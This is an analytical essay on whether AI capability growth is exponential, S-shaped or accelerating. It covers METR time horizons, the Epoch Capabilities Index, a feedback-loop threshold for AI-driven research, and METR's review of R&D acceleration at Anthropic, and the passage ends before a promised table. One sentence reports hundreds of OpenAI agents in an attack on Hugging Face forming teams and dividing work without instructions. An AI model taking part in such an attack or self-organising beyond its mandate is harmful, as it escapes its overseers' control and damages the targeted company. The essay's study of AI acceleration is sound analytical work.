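In September 2026 OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents working for 88 hours had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Persistence seems to have made up for whatever judgement the agents lacked. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in an argument reproduced on the economics blog Noahpinion, says AI progressed rapidly in mathematics by combining incredible persistence with a superhuman ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields. He thinks AI research is surprisingly similar, with plenty of easy discoveries that nobody has had the patience to make. Paul Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, also expects AI to start automating AI research as it has mathematics, and expects capabilities to improve much faster within a year or two as a result.

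Patel's point about connecting fields is a direct answer to Weitzman and the burden of knowledge, because a model that knows every speciality can examine the 90% of pairs that fall between human experts. The announcement is weaker evidence for persistence or swarms. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who works on teams of agents, said he had no evidence that the proof needed 10,000 agents, and 1,000 might have done nearly as well. "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent," he said, giving most of it to the underlying model.

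Mathematics also provides outside help in selecting both questions and answers. Mathematicians had already chosen Navier–Stokes as a question worth answering, and a proof is either right or wrong. In his earlier essay, Naam agrees that AI will become superhuman in fields where a program can check the answers, but he doubts that this carries over to judgement elsewhere. Some AI research is as easy to check as a proof, but the two questions that Kirgis and colleagues set were not. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows how much progress at the leading companies depends on such hard-to-check questions.

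In the one direct test, simply giving agents more time did little to improve their results. Wang and colleagues found that agents on a machine-learning task averaged 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after twelve. Two agents that shared notes for six hours, using the same total agent-hours, scored 5.4 points higher. An agent given more time mostly refines the approach it already has, so adding a second agent with its own approach helps more.

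### Learning what to examine

AI systems might be able to learn to select what to examine. Brown said in June 2025 that attempts to make AI agents cooperate had not worked very well. OpenAI then trained some of its models alongside other agents, gave them ways to exchange messages and rewarded them for reaching shared goals. By July 2026, in the attack on the AI company Hugging Face, hundreds of OpenAI's agents were forming teams and dividing up work without instructions. Dividing up work is part of deciding who examines what, so training can improve at least some of this ability.

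Choosing research directions is harder to train, because it requires a reliable signal of which choices were good. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers could provide one. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision, and the human experts agreed with its verdicts. If it can recognise good research, developers could use its judgements as rewards, and the agents might improve quickly, as they have in mathematics. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. A second AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, which encouraged the agents.

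Testing AI reviewers on a mix of strong and weak papers would show whether they can tell the two apart. But even a reviewer that passed would be judging finished work, after the agent had spent its time and money. To help an agent at the start of a project, the reviewer would have to predict which of several untested ideas will succeed. The only sure way to train it to do that is to pursue many ideas, including unpromising ones, far enough to see which succeed.

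## Fitting growth curves to AI test results

If a shortage of data, computing power or good judgement were already slowing AI's progress, the slowdown should eventually show up in its test results. Researchers have fitted exponentials, S-curves and several other shapes to these results, and some have reached opposite conclusions from the same data.

### How late an S-curve becomes visible

A logistic curve has a proportional growth rate of c(1 − K/M), where K is its current level, M is its ceiling and c is the growth rate of the corresponding exponential. At 10% of its ceiling, its proportional growth rate is therefore only 10% lower than the exponential's. The table compares the two curves from the same starting point, far below the ceiling, and gives their levels as a share of the ceiling.

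| Exponential | Logistic | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 11% | 10% | 10% |
| 33% | 25% | 25% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 300% | 75% | 75% |

METR puts the uncertainty in one model's time horizon at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for recent models that solve most of its tasks. METR's Thomas Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5. A logistic curve doesn't drop to half the value of the exponential it first followed until its inflection point, so researchers can't detect the S-shape from one model's result before then. They can detect it earlier from a long series of models, partly because comparisons between models are somewhat more accurate than the individual estimates.

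Estimating the ceiling is harder still, because an error of a few percentage points in the growth rate can change the estimate from ten times the current level to infinity. A logistic curve implies a ceiling of ten times the current level if growth has slowed by 10%, and a hundred times if it has slowed by 1%. If growth hasn't slowed at all, the fit gives no finite ceiling.

METR gives a similar reason for not fitting a logistic curve to time horizons. It has seen no sign of a slowdown, and without one, small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a good reason to distrust any particular estimate, but it doesn't show that no ceiling exists.

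### Why test scores bend anyway

Scores on a single benchmark can't settle the question, because they can't exceed 100%. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2 in Epoch AI's equation. The table shows three series of models that start with a capability of 130 and reach 150 in year 2. Capability rises steadily in the first series, at an increasing rate in the second and at a decreasing rate in the third.

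| Year | Steady: capability | Score | Speeding up: capability | Score | Slowing down: capability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 2% | 130 | 2% | 130 | 2% |
| 1 | 140 | 12% | 137.5 | 8% | 144 | 23% |
| 2 | 150 | 50% | 150 | 50% | 150 | 50% |
| 3 | 160 | 88% | 167.5 | 97% | 154 | 69% |
| 4 | 170 | 98% | 190 | 100% | 158 | 83% |

All three sets of scores follow an S-curve, although none of the capabilities has a ceiling. Scores that levelled off at 60% would be more informative, as long as the remaining questions were sound, because there would still be room for higher scores.

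METR's time horizon avoids this problem in principle, because a duration has no upper limit. But METR can only measure time horizons with the tasks it has.

### An exponential and an S-curve through the same data

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. They plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line, which is equivalent to fitting an exponential to the horizon itself. The line had an R² of 0.98. Linear and hyperbolic curves for the horizon fitted much worse, and a fitted S-curve had its inflection point far in the future.

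In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani challenged this result in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted an S-curve to METR's results for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, which had already passed. They concluded that a plateau in the near future was at least plausible.

The two results differ partly because the groups measured error differently. METR measured it in the logarithm of the horizon, so overestimating a horizon by 20% counts the same whether the horizon is two minutes or two hours. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself. A 20% error then adds 0.16 to the total for a model with a two-minute horizon and about 750 for GPT-5, whose horizon is 137 minutes, so their curve depends almost entirely on the last few models. The horizons of those models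 rose roughly in a straight line between late 2024 and late 2025, as an S-curve does around its midpoint.

Ge and colleagues also proposed an explanation for a coming plateau. They treat a model's horizon as the product of two technologies:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is what the model can do without special training in reasoning, and "reasoning" is zero for models that lack this training. The two γs are constants. Each technology follows its own S-curve. Ge and colleagues fitted this model to METR's task results and estimated that base capability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, two months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, and that reasoning would pass its own on 6 June 2026. On this account, growth looked like one long exponential because reasoning became the main source of progress just as gains from the older methods were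 slowing.

A theorem in the paper describes what happens when several technologies combine in this way. It multiplies k S-curves whose inflection points are a distance α apart:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

Here x is time, σ(x) is the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and α is at least 2. Before any of the curves bends, the product grows exponentially, like e^(kx). Between the first and last inflection points it follows roughly

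f(x) ≈ exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²)

and after the last one it stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling itself. With three well-separated curves, the growth rate is about 3 at first, then 2, then 1, and finally close to 0. A new technology has to arrive before the last one flattens, or growth stops. Kurzweil's series of S-curves depends on the same condition.

The theorem does not account for the speed-up in AI progress in 2024, because the percentage growth rate of a product of this kind can only fall. The two-part model can reproduce a speed-up because it adds 1 to the reasoning term, so reasoning contributes little at first and then a lot. The theorem therefore supports the claim that growth ends without new breakthroughs more strongly than the claim that this process produced the recent record.

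### How much the errors prove

Ge and colleagues compared five fits by mean squared error. The last column shows the square root of that error, which is a typical error in minutes if they measured horizons in minutes.

| Fit | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27.37 | 5 minutes |
| Two-part model with S-curves | 203.69 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 minutes |
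| Two-part model with flexible curves | 511.80 | 23 minutes |
| Two-part model with exponentials | 2,874.67 | 54 minutes |

The large gap between 27.37 and 339.93 comes from a comparison that is biased towards the S-curve. Ge and colleagues fitted the S-curve to minimise this particular error, while METR fitted its exponential to minimise the error in logarithms. The S-curve also has three adjustable numbers to the exponential's two.

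The bottom row shows how misleading such a comparison can be. The two-part model with exponentials becomes an ordinary exponential when its reasoning term is close to zero, so it should be able to fit at least as well as METR's curve. It did far worse because Ge and colleagues fitted it to successes and failures on individual tasks but then judged it by squared error in minutes.

They acknowledge both problems and call the comparison unfair. They also note that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it, that nobody has confirmed that the two technologies multiply, and that other technologies may matter too. They consider continued exponential growth plausible and say they wanted to show how fragile the forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous one. They suggest checking which curve better predicts the results of later models.

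### What later models showed

Results from later models can test the single S-curve, because it predicts a ceiling. GPT-5 came out two months after the inflection point, when the curve was already above half its ceiling. The curve passes close to GPT-5's 137 minutes, so the ceiling can't be much more than five hours.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR later estimated at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Both are well above the ceiling, but METR had changed its methods in the meantime. In January 2026 it moved to a larger set of tasks and new testing software, and re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. Most of the new figures were within the old margins of error, but GPT-5's rose from 137 to 214 minutes. Raising the ceiling in the same proportion gives about eight hours, still below both horizons.

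We can't rule out a ceiling of eight hours from the Opus 4.6 result alone, because the model's true horizon might be half the estimate. But for that ceiling to hold, the estimate for Mythos Preview would also have to be at least twice the true value, which makes the single S-curve hard to defend.

This test doesn't rule out the two-part model, because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and METR added both AI models before then. Both forecasts seem to have been too low. GPT-5's time horizon was 214 minutes in August 2025. Doubling every seven months from there would give about six and a half hours by February 2026, while doubling every 89 days, the rate since 2024 in METR's January figures, would give nearly 15 hours. The measured horizon was 12 hours, which is closer to the faster trend.

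Part of that speed came from a modelling mistake that METR corrected in March 2026. The software that fitted each model's success curve penalised steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. METR found that this tended to raise the 50% horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones, so growth looked faster than it was. The correction reduced recent horizons by at most 20%, so the mistake can't explain a rise from under four hours to 12.

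The tasks are a bigger problem. According to *How to game the METR plot* (2025), the earlier set had only 14 tasks that take people one to four hours, so one or two extra successes could noticeably raise a model's horizon. The lengths of the longest tasks are also the least certain, because few people have completed them. A statistician who works with METR estimated that only about five of the 30 longest tasks had measured human times, while the rest had estimated ones. A horizon near the top of the range therefore depends on a few results and on estimated human times.

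### Four curves that fit equally well

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), the statistician Jonas Moss fitted four growth curves to METR's newer data. He gave each AI model an ability score on a logarithmic scale, so a straight line in ability means exponential growth in the time horizon. All four fitted about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely. The table shows the average predicted date for models to reach a 50% success rate on very long tasks.

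| Ability over time | Time horizon | One-month tasks | 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | faster than exponential | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | faster than exponential | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | S-shaped | almost never | almost never |

Even once models can do month-long tasks, it might not be clear which curve is right. The 95% range for their arrival is March 2028 to May 2029 with the straight line and March 2027 to October 2028 with the quadratic, so arrival in the summer of 2028 would fit both.

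Moss also fitted a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. The data barely changed the range of dates he had assumed, so they contained almost no information about when, or whether, this might happen. METR staff replied that some of his curves would probably fit poorly if he included models from 2019 onwards. When he added the older models, the curves still fitted about equally well, though none of the smooth ones matched a visible bend in 2024 well. His power law allowed for slower-than-exponential growth, but the data didn't support it.

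The straight line implied a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% range of 3.7 to 5.1. Moss warned that the ranges are too narrow because he treated the human times as exact. He also disputed METR's 80% horizons. For one leading model, he estimated about five minutes, compared with METR's 42. The statistician who works with METR got figures for recent models about twice as high as METR's. These disagreements greatly affect estimates of what a model can do today, but they affect the shape of the curve much less. If every horizon is too high by the same factor, correcting the error lowers the whole line without changing its slope.

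### Whether a tenfold rise always means the same

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, October 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight-line relationship with a flexible curve fitted to the data.

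The flexible curve was close to straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat, so a task that takes a person half an hour is only slightly harder for AI than one that takes two minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flexible curve predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than the straight line did on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement in prediction came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly those of the GPT-4 era.

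They also found that repeated attempts add less information than METR's method assumes. If attempts were independent, an AI would either pass all its attempts at a task or fail all of them in about 60% of cases. The actual figure was 83%.

As Nguyen and Fithian say, these corrections don't challenge the exponential trend. They plotted the models' underlying ability without converting it into human time, and the rescaled result matched METR's original horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). The flat stretch is short enough that it hardly affects ability scores based on the whole set of tasks.

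Their warning concerns tasks longer than METR's, which go up to about 30 hours. Nobody knows how quickly difficulty rises with length beyond that. If there is another flat stretch between, say, two days and two weeks, a small gain in ability would make the time horizon rise sharply, and growth would look explosive. If there is a steep stretch, steady gains in ability would look like a plateau. A bend in future time horizons could therefore come from the tasks rather than the models.

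### The November 2026 update

METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In their update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report fast progress in the abilities that matter for AI research and say this progress is becoming harder to measure.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Models did less well on tasks that require judgement. When models designed evaluations, METR staff judged none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

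The update counts against a plateau in the summer of 2026, at least for tasks that a computer can check. It is weaker evidence about other tasks. METR had already found that horizons on visual computer tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than on its software tasks, though horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software. Growth rates can also differ between kinds of work, so AI might improve exponentially at programming but much more slowly at research judgement.

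Naam makes this argument with records of real work at OpenAI. In his September essay, he reports that OpenAI's models completed research tasks of about 15 minutes without help 80% of the time. Using Epoch AI's rule of thumb, he calculates that benchmarks would suggest about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, 16 times as long. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, from November, he adds that OpenAI's internal figure grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

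This is useful evidence that benchmark horizons overstate how much research AI can do alone, but it is weaker evidence about the growth rate, because researchers probably give better models harder work. If they do, success on tasks of a given length could stay flat while ability rises. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks.

### The straight line in the ECI

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, so it doesn't level off when one of them reaches 100%. According to Epoch AI, its leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, in close to a straight line. Models without reasoning training gained only six points a year. This difference fits Ge and colleagues' view that reasoning has driven recent growth, though developers may also have put less effort into models without it.

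If five points still correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, a gain of 14 points a year means the time horizon grows exponentially, doubling every 4.3 months, the same as Moss's estimate. Each year's gain also multiplies the odds of success by about 3 on WeirdML and about 19 on ARC-AGI.

Epoch AI found that the leading score rose by about eight points a year until April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, although the earliest scores are very uncertain. At eight points a year, the time horizon would double every seven and a half months, close to the seven months that Kwa and colleagues first reported. Growth in METR's own series also sped up in October 2024, by 40%.

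If reasoning training was a one-off improvement, growth moved from one exponential to a faster one and will keep the new pace until something else changes. If it was the first of several improvements, each arriving sooner than the last, growth is faster than exponential. A fit with two straight segments can't distinguish these possibilities. Epoch AI checks for further changes by looking for an upward bend in the logarithm of METR's horizons.

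The ECI can also test the plateau that Ge and colleagues expected. On a logarithmic scale, an S-curve starts to flatten well before its inflection point, where its slope is half what it was at the start. An inflection in June 2026 should therefore have slowed the index that summer. From GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025, steady growth of 14 points a year would reach 165 in September 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that month, and Epoch AI gave it a score of 167.

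One model's score can't settle the question. If growth had halved six months before Astra's release, the predicted score would have been only 3.5 points lower. That is about the width of Epoch AI's 90% interval for OpenAI's o3, which runs from 145.3 to 148.5. Epoch AI also recalculates the whole index whenever it adds models and benchmarks, which can shift earlier scores by a few points, according to the data site Globaia.

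A steady line also doesn't show whether AI is speeding up its own development. Computing power and spending grew exponentially over the same period and could have produced the line without that feedback, much as faster computers raised chess ratings.

Public models may also lag behind what companies have built. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that public results could fit an unchanged rate of progress with a single jump at Mythos, but argues that unreleased models rule this out. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's internal index, which includes unreleased models, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

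### What would count against each model

The table sets out what each growth model predicts if the five-point rule holds.

| Growth model | Time horizon | ECI | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | doubling time stays the same | straight line | doubling times that keep shrinking or lengthening across many models and several sets of tasks |
| Faster than exponential | each doubling takes less time than the last | bends upwards | a constant doubling time even as AI takes over much more of the research |
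| Diminishing returns, no ceiling | each doubling takes longer, unless inputs grow fast enough to compensate | bends downwards but keeps rising | steady or faster doublings after growth in computing power and staff has slowed |
| S-curve | levels off at a fixed length | levels off at a fixed score | models that pass the predicted ceiling by more than the margin of error |

The S-curve is testable only if it has a definite ceiling. Otherwise, anyone can raise the ceiling when a better AI model appears. Ge and colleagues' single S-curve was useful because it had a definite ceiling, even though later AI models' results contradicted it.

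Some of this evidence would be hard to collect. Companies keep increasing their computing power, so public data may never show what happens when that growth stops. Researchers would also need to check any jump that follows a change of tasks against the old tasks, in case the new ones only measured difficulty differently.

Even good evidence about the present curve can't establish its long-run shape. Ord's study for Forethought gives the example of a capability that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If that pattern continued, capability would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. This is faster than any exponential and at first looks like a hyperbola, but unlike a hyperbola it never becomes infinite in a finite time. Weak growth now could also be followed by much stronger growth later.

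Ord still counts returns above the threshold for acceleration as some evidence for an explosion, and returns below it as some evidence against one. But near that threshold, a difference as small as that between growth exponents of 0.99 and 1.01 can change the outcome, and no current measure of AI capability is that precise.

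## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

A growth curve shows how fast AI capability is rising, but not whether AI is speeding up its own development. To find that out, researchers have to measure how much a better model helps with research and how much that research improves the next model. In 2026, a group of economists calculated how strong this feedback loop would have to be to sustain itself, and METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic looking for its effects.

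### Multiplying around the loop

Cunningham and colleagues describe each step of the loop by its elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 1% gain in the efficiency of training algorithms makes models 2% more capable, and that each 1% gain in capability speeds up the discovery of new improvements by 0.3%. One trip around the loop then turns a 1% gain into a 0.6% gain, because 2 × 0.3 = 0.6.

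Past discoveries also make later ones easier or harder to find, even without AI. If this effect adds 0.2, the total is 0.8. Acceleration is self-sustaining if

direct effect + (efficiency's effect on capability × capability's effect on discovery) > 1

This total is the growth exponent r, treating algorithmic efficiency as the stock of knowledge. At r = 0.8, the percentage growth rate falls. If the loop strengthened from 0.6 to 0.9, r would be 1.1 and the percentage growth rate would rise, even with no extra staff or chips.

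The elasticities can change as AI improves, so a total above 1 may not last. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" because AI will help with some parts of training more than others, and the parts it helps less will then limit overall progress (Amdahl's law). Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, code that uses a chip at 50% of its full speed can become at most twice as fast.

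### The 15% threshold

To compare their condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite it as a product of three terms:

returns to research × research effort's response to capability × capability's response to efficiency > 1

The returns to research are the ratio λ/β from Jones's law. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, which makes this term 1. They estimate the last term using the Epoch Capabilities Index. Past models trained with three times as much compute have scored about 7 points higher on the index, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that tripling efficiency has the same effect. In their units, this term is 6.5.

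They have almost no evidence on the middle term, so they calculate how large it would have to be. It comes to 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

The threshold can be seen in a year when efficiency triples, which raises the index by about 7 points. If each point adds 15% to research effort, effort almost triples, about as much as added staff and chips have been increasing it each year. Efficiency could then triple again with no further growth in staff or chips. If each point adds only 9%, effort would rise 1.85-fold, and progress would slow unless the company kept adding staff and chips.

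The 9% is Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate of the actual return. They start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey that Anthropic published in April 2026, its engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded, which gives a loop strength of 0.56, well short of 1.

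### How firm the 9% is

The fourfold figure is the weakest input, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, the figure would mean AI helps Anthropic as much as if its technical staff did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. The essay describes this as very unlikely. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and how Anthropic framed the questions.

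The calculation also combines a survey about one model, Mythos Preview, with the score of another, Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview scored higher than Opus 4.8, the gain per point would be lower.

A fourfold gain in engineers' productivity also increases research effort less than fourfold, because research needs computing power too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. The table shows how the result changes if researchers' work gets a third of the weight, or if the true productivity gain is twofold. Twofold is the top of the range that technical workers reported in a METR survey.

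| Productivity gain over 16 ECI points | Weight of researchers' work | Research effort gained per point | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | all | 9% | 0.56 |
| 2 times | all | 4% | 0.28 |
| 4 times | one-third | 3% | 0.19 |
| 2 times | one-third | 1.5% | 0.09 |

In the bottom two rows, the loop would have to be about 5 and 11 times as strong to sustain itself. Naam similarly thinks it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger.

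The recent return could also be higher than 9% a point. That figure is an average over 16 points, and recent points have probably helped researchers more than earlier ones. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, the recent return would be 19% a point, which is above the threshold.

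The returns to research are also uncertain. One estimate they cite puts the growth in efficiency across all stages of training at tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would raise the returns from 1 to 2.1 and the loop strength from 0.56 to 1.18, so the same survey would imply self-sustaining acceleration. But research effort may also have grown faster than they assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Counting that growth would lower the estimated returns.

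Better algorithms may also depend on more training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that past improvements helped large models more than small ones, and illustrate the problem with an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T

A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A further to 1,000 leaves capability at 100. In that case, even a company with brilliant automated researchers would have to wait for more chips to increase capability further.

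These problems are large enough that the loop's value could be above or below 1. The calculation is more useful for showing what to measure than for showing whether an explosion has begun.

### Narrow and broad gains

Even a loop above 1 might produce only the narrow acceleration described earlier, because Cunningham and colleagues' condition includes narrow capability, which helps AI find better algorithms, but not broad capability, which is useful in the wider economy.

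Whether broad capability also accelerates depends on how much of each algorithmic gain carries over to it. Suppose the loop and the direct effect add up to 1.2, so efficiency accelerates. If each 1% gain in efficiency also shrinks the carry-over to broad capability by 0.3%, the total for broad capability is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, and its growth would slow even while AI research kept getting faster.

The split between narrow and broad abilities may not last, because a narrow system might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while people use it. Progress on easily checked tasks would then lead to much broader progress. In an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, agents did all the engineering but chose poor research directions, which suggests that narrow and broad abilities also differ within AI research.

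### What Anthropic measures

According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic says Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company merges into its software. It also says Claude succeeded on 76% of the hardest and least specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In a test of speeding up training code, Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic published these figures days after filing to go public, and nobody has audited them.

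These measurements also cover only part of the work needed for AI to speed up its own development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Writing code is only one part of research, and a model that speeds up a test program 52-fold doesn't make real training runs 52 times faster.

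Another measure compares Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. This comes closer to measuring the judgement that automated research needs, but it doesn't measure how much faster the research went.

Anthropic estimated in its August risk report that AI had significantly sped up research overall but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga (2026). The company had become less confident in this estimate because models were reaching the maximum scores on its most concrete tests.

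METR read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate of the speed-up was just below a factor of two. It adds that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

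### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR's own investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It drew on internal test scores, records of training compute and staffing, and about 15 interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

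METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They include the 1.9-fold acceleration since October 2025 mentioned earlier (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which METR measured with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic therefore made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its earlier pace.

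That interval doesn't cover every uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. Overall, METR put the rate at around twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as high.

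Infobae explains that Anthropic had reported a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and that METR's estimate was higher because it included newer models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the codenames of these unreleased models as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and reports that their training finished in July, August–September and September–October. These dates are a month or two apart, but training runs can overlap, so the gaps don't show how long it took for one model to help build the next.

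METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the rate of progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would have been 1.2 times the original. AI would then be making progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2), or somewhat more if it was helping before the acceleration.

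Employees reported much larger effects in informal polls. Users of the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and individual gains are not the same as company-wide gains. The reported 12-fold gain and the smaller overall effect can still both be roughly right, because by Amdahl's law, making 45% of the work 12 times as fast speeds up the whole by a factor of 1.7.

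The opening of METR's report, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, explains that a marked acceleration would be surprising because of diminishing returns and the need for more computing power. If returns to research are 1, research effort has to triple every year to keep efficiency tripling, and grow ninefold a year to double that growth rate. Most of METR's staff on the project had needed persuading, and the team still disagreed about how to interpret the evidence.

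The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks. Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that these are tasks a program or a language model can grade, so progress on messier work may be slower. But METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and noted that AECI has sometimes understated gains in practical usefulness.

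METR found no evidence that algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data would stop further progress in the next 12 months. This is the most direct evidence yet on these limits, because outsiders usually can't see how much of each a company has. But METR had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and was not confident in its conclusion.

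Readers can't check most of this and have to rely on METR's judgement, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. He argued, plausibly, that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and help other companies go faster. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

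### Why a doubled rate fits several curves

A loop too weak to sustain itself can still double the rate of progress. Suppose new staff and chips raise efficiency by 1%, and the loop has a strength of 0.5. Better AI then adds another 0.5%, which leads to another 0.25%, and so on, for a total of 2%. In the simplest version of Cunningham and colleagues' model, with returns to research of 1 and steady growth in staff and chips, long-run growth is multiplied by

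1 / (1 − loop strength)

| Loop strength | Growth compared with no loop |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.3 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.56 | 2.3 times |
| 0.67 | 3 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |
| 1 or more | keeps accelerating |

METR's range of 1.3 to 3 therefore fits loop strengths from about 0.25 to 0.67. Cunningham and colleagues' rough figure of 0.56 would slightly more than double the rate. Both estimates are so uncertain that the agreement may be a coincidence, and the formula leaves out growth in training compute, which also makes models more capable. But the formula shows that a doubled rate could simply be a steeper exponential, which would become less steep if staff and chips stopped growing.

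A loop above 1 could also double the rate of progress before growth becomes much faster. In Chan and colleagues' calculation of ever-shorter doublings, progress is more than twice as fast after ten and a half months, so a measurement in month 11 would roughly match METR's.

An acceleration could also come from an S-curve in the index itself, or from a new training method that brings rapid gains before it approaches its own ceiling. A single logistic curve for the time horizon can't explain an acceleration, because its percentage growth rate only falls. The table shows three invented futures for an index that used to rise by 10 points a year.

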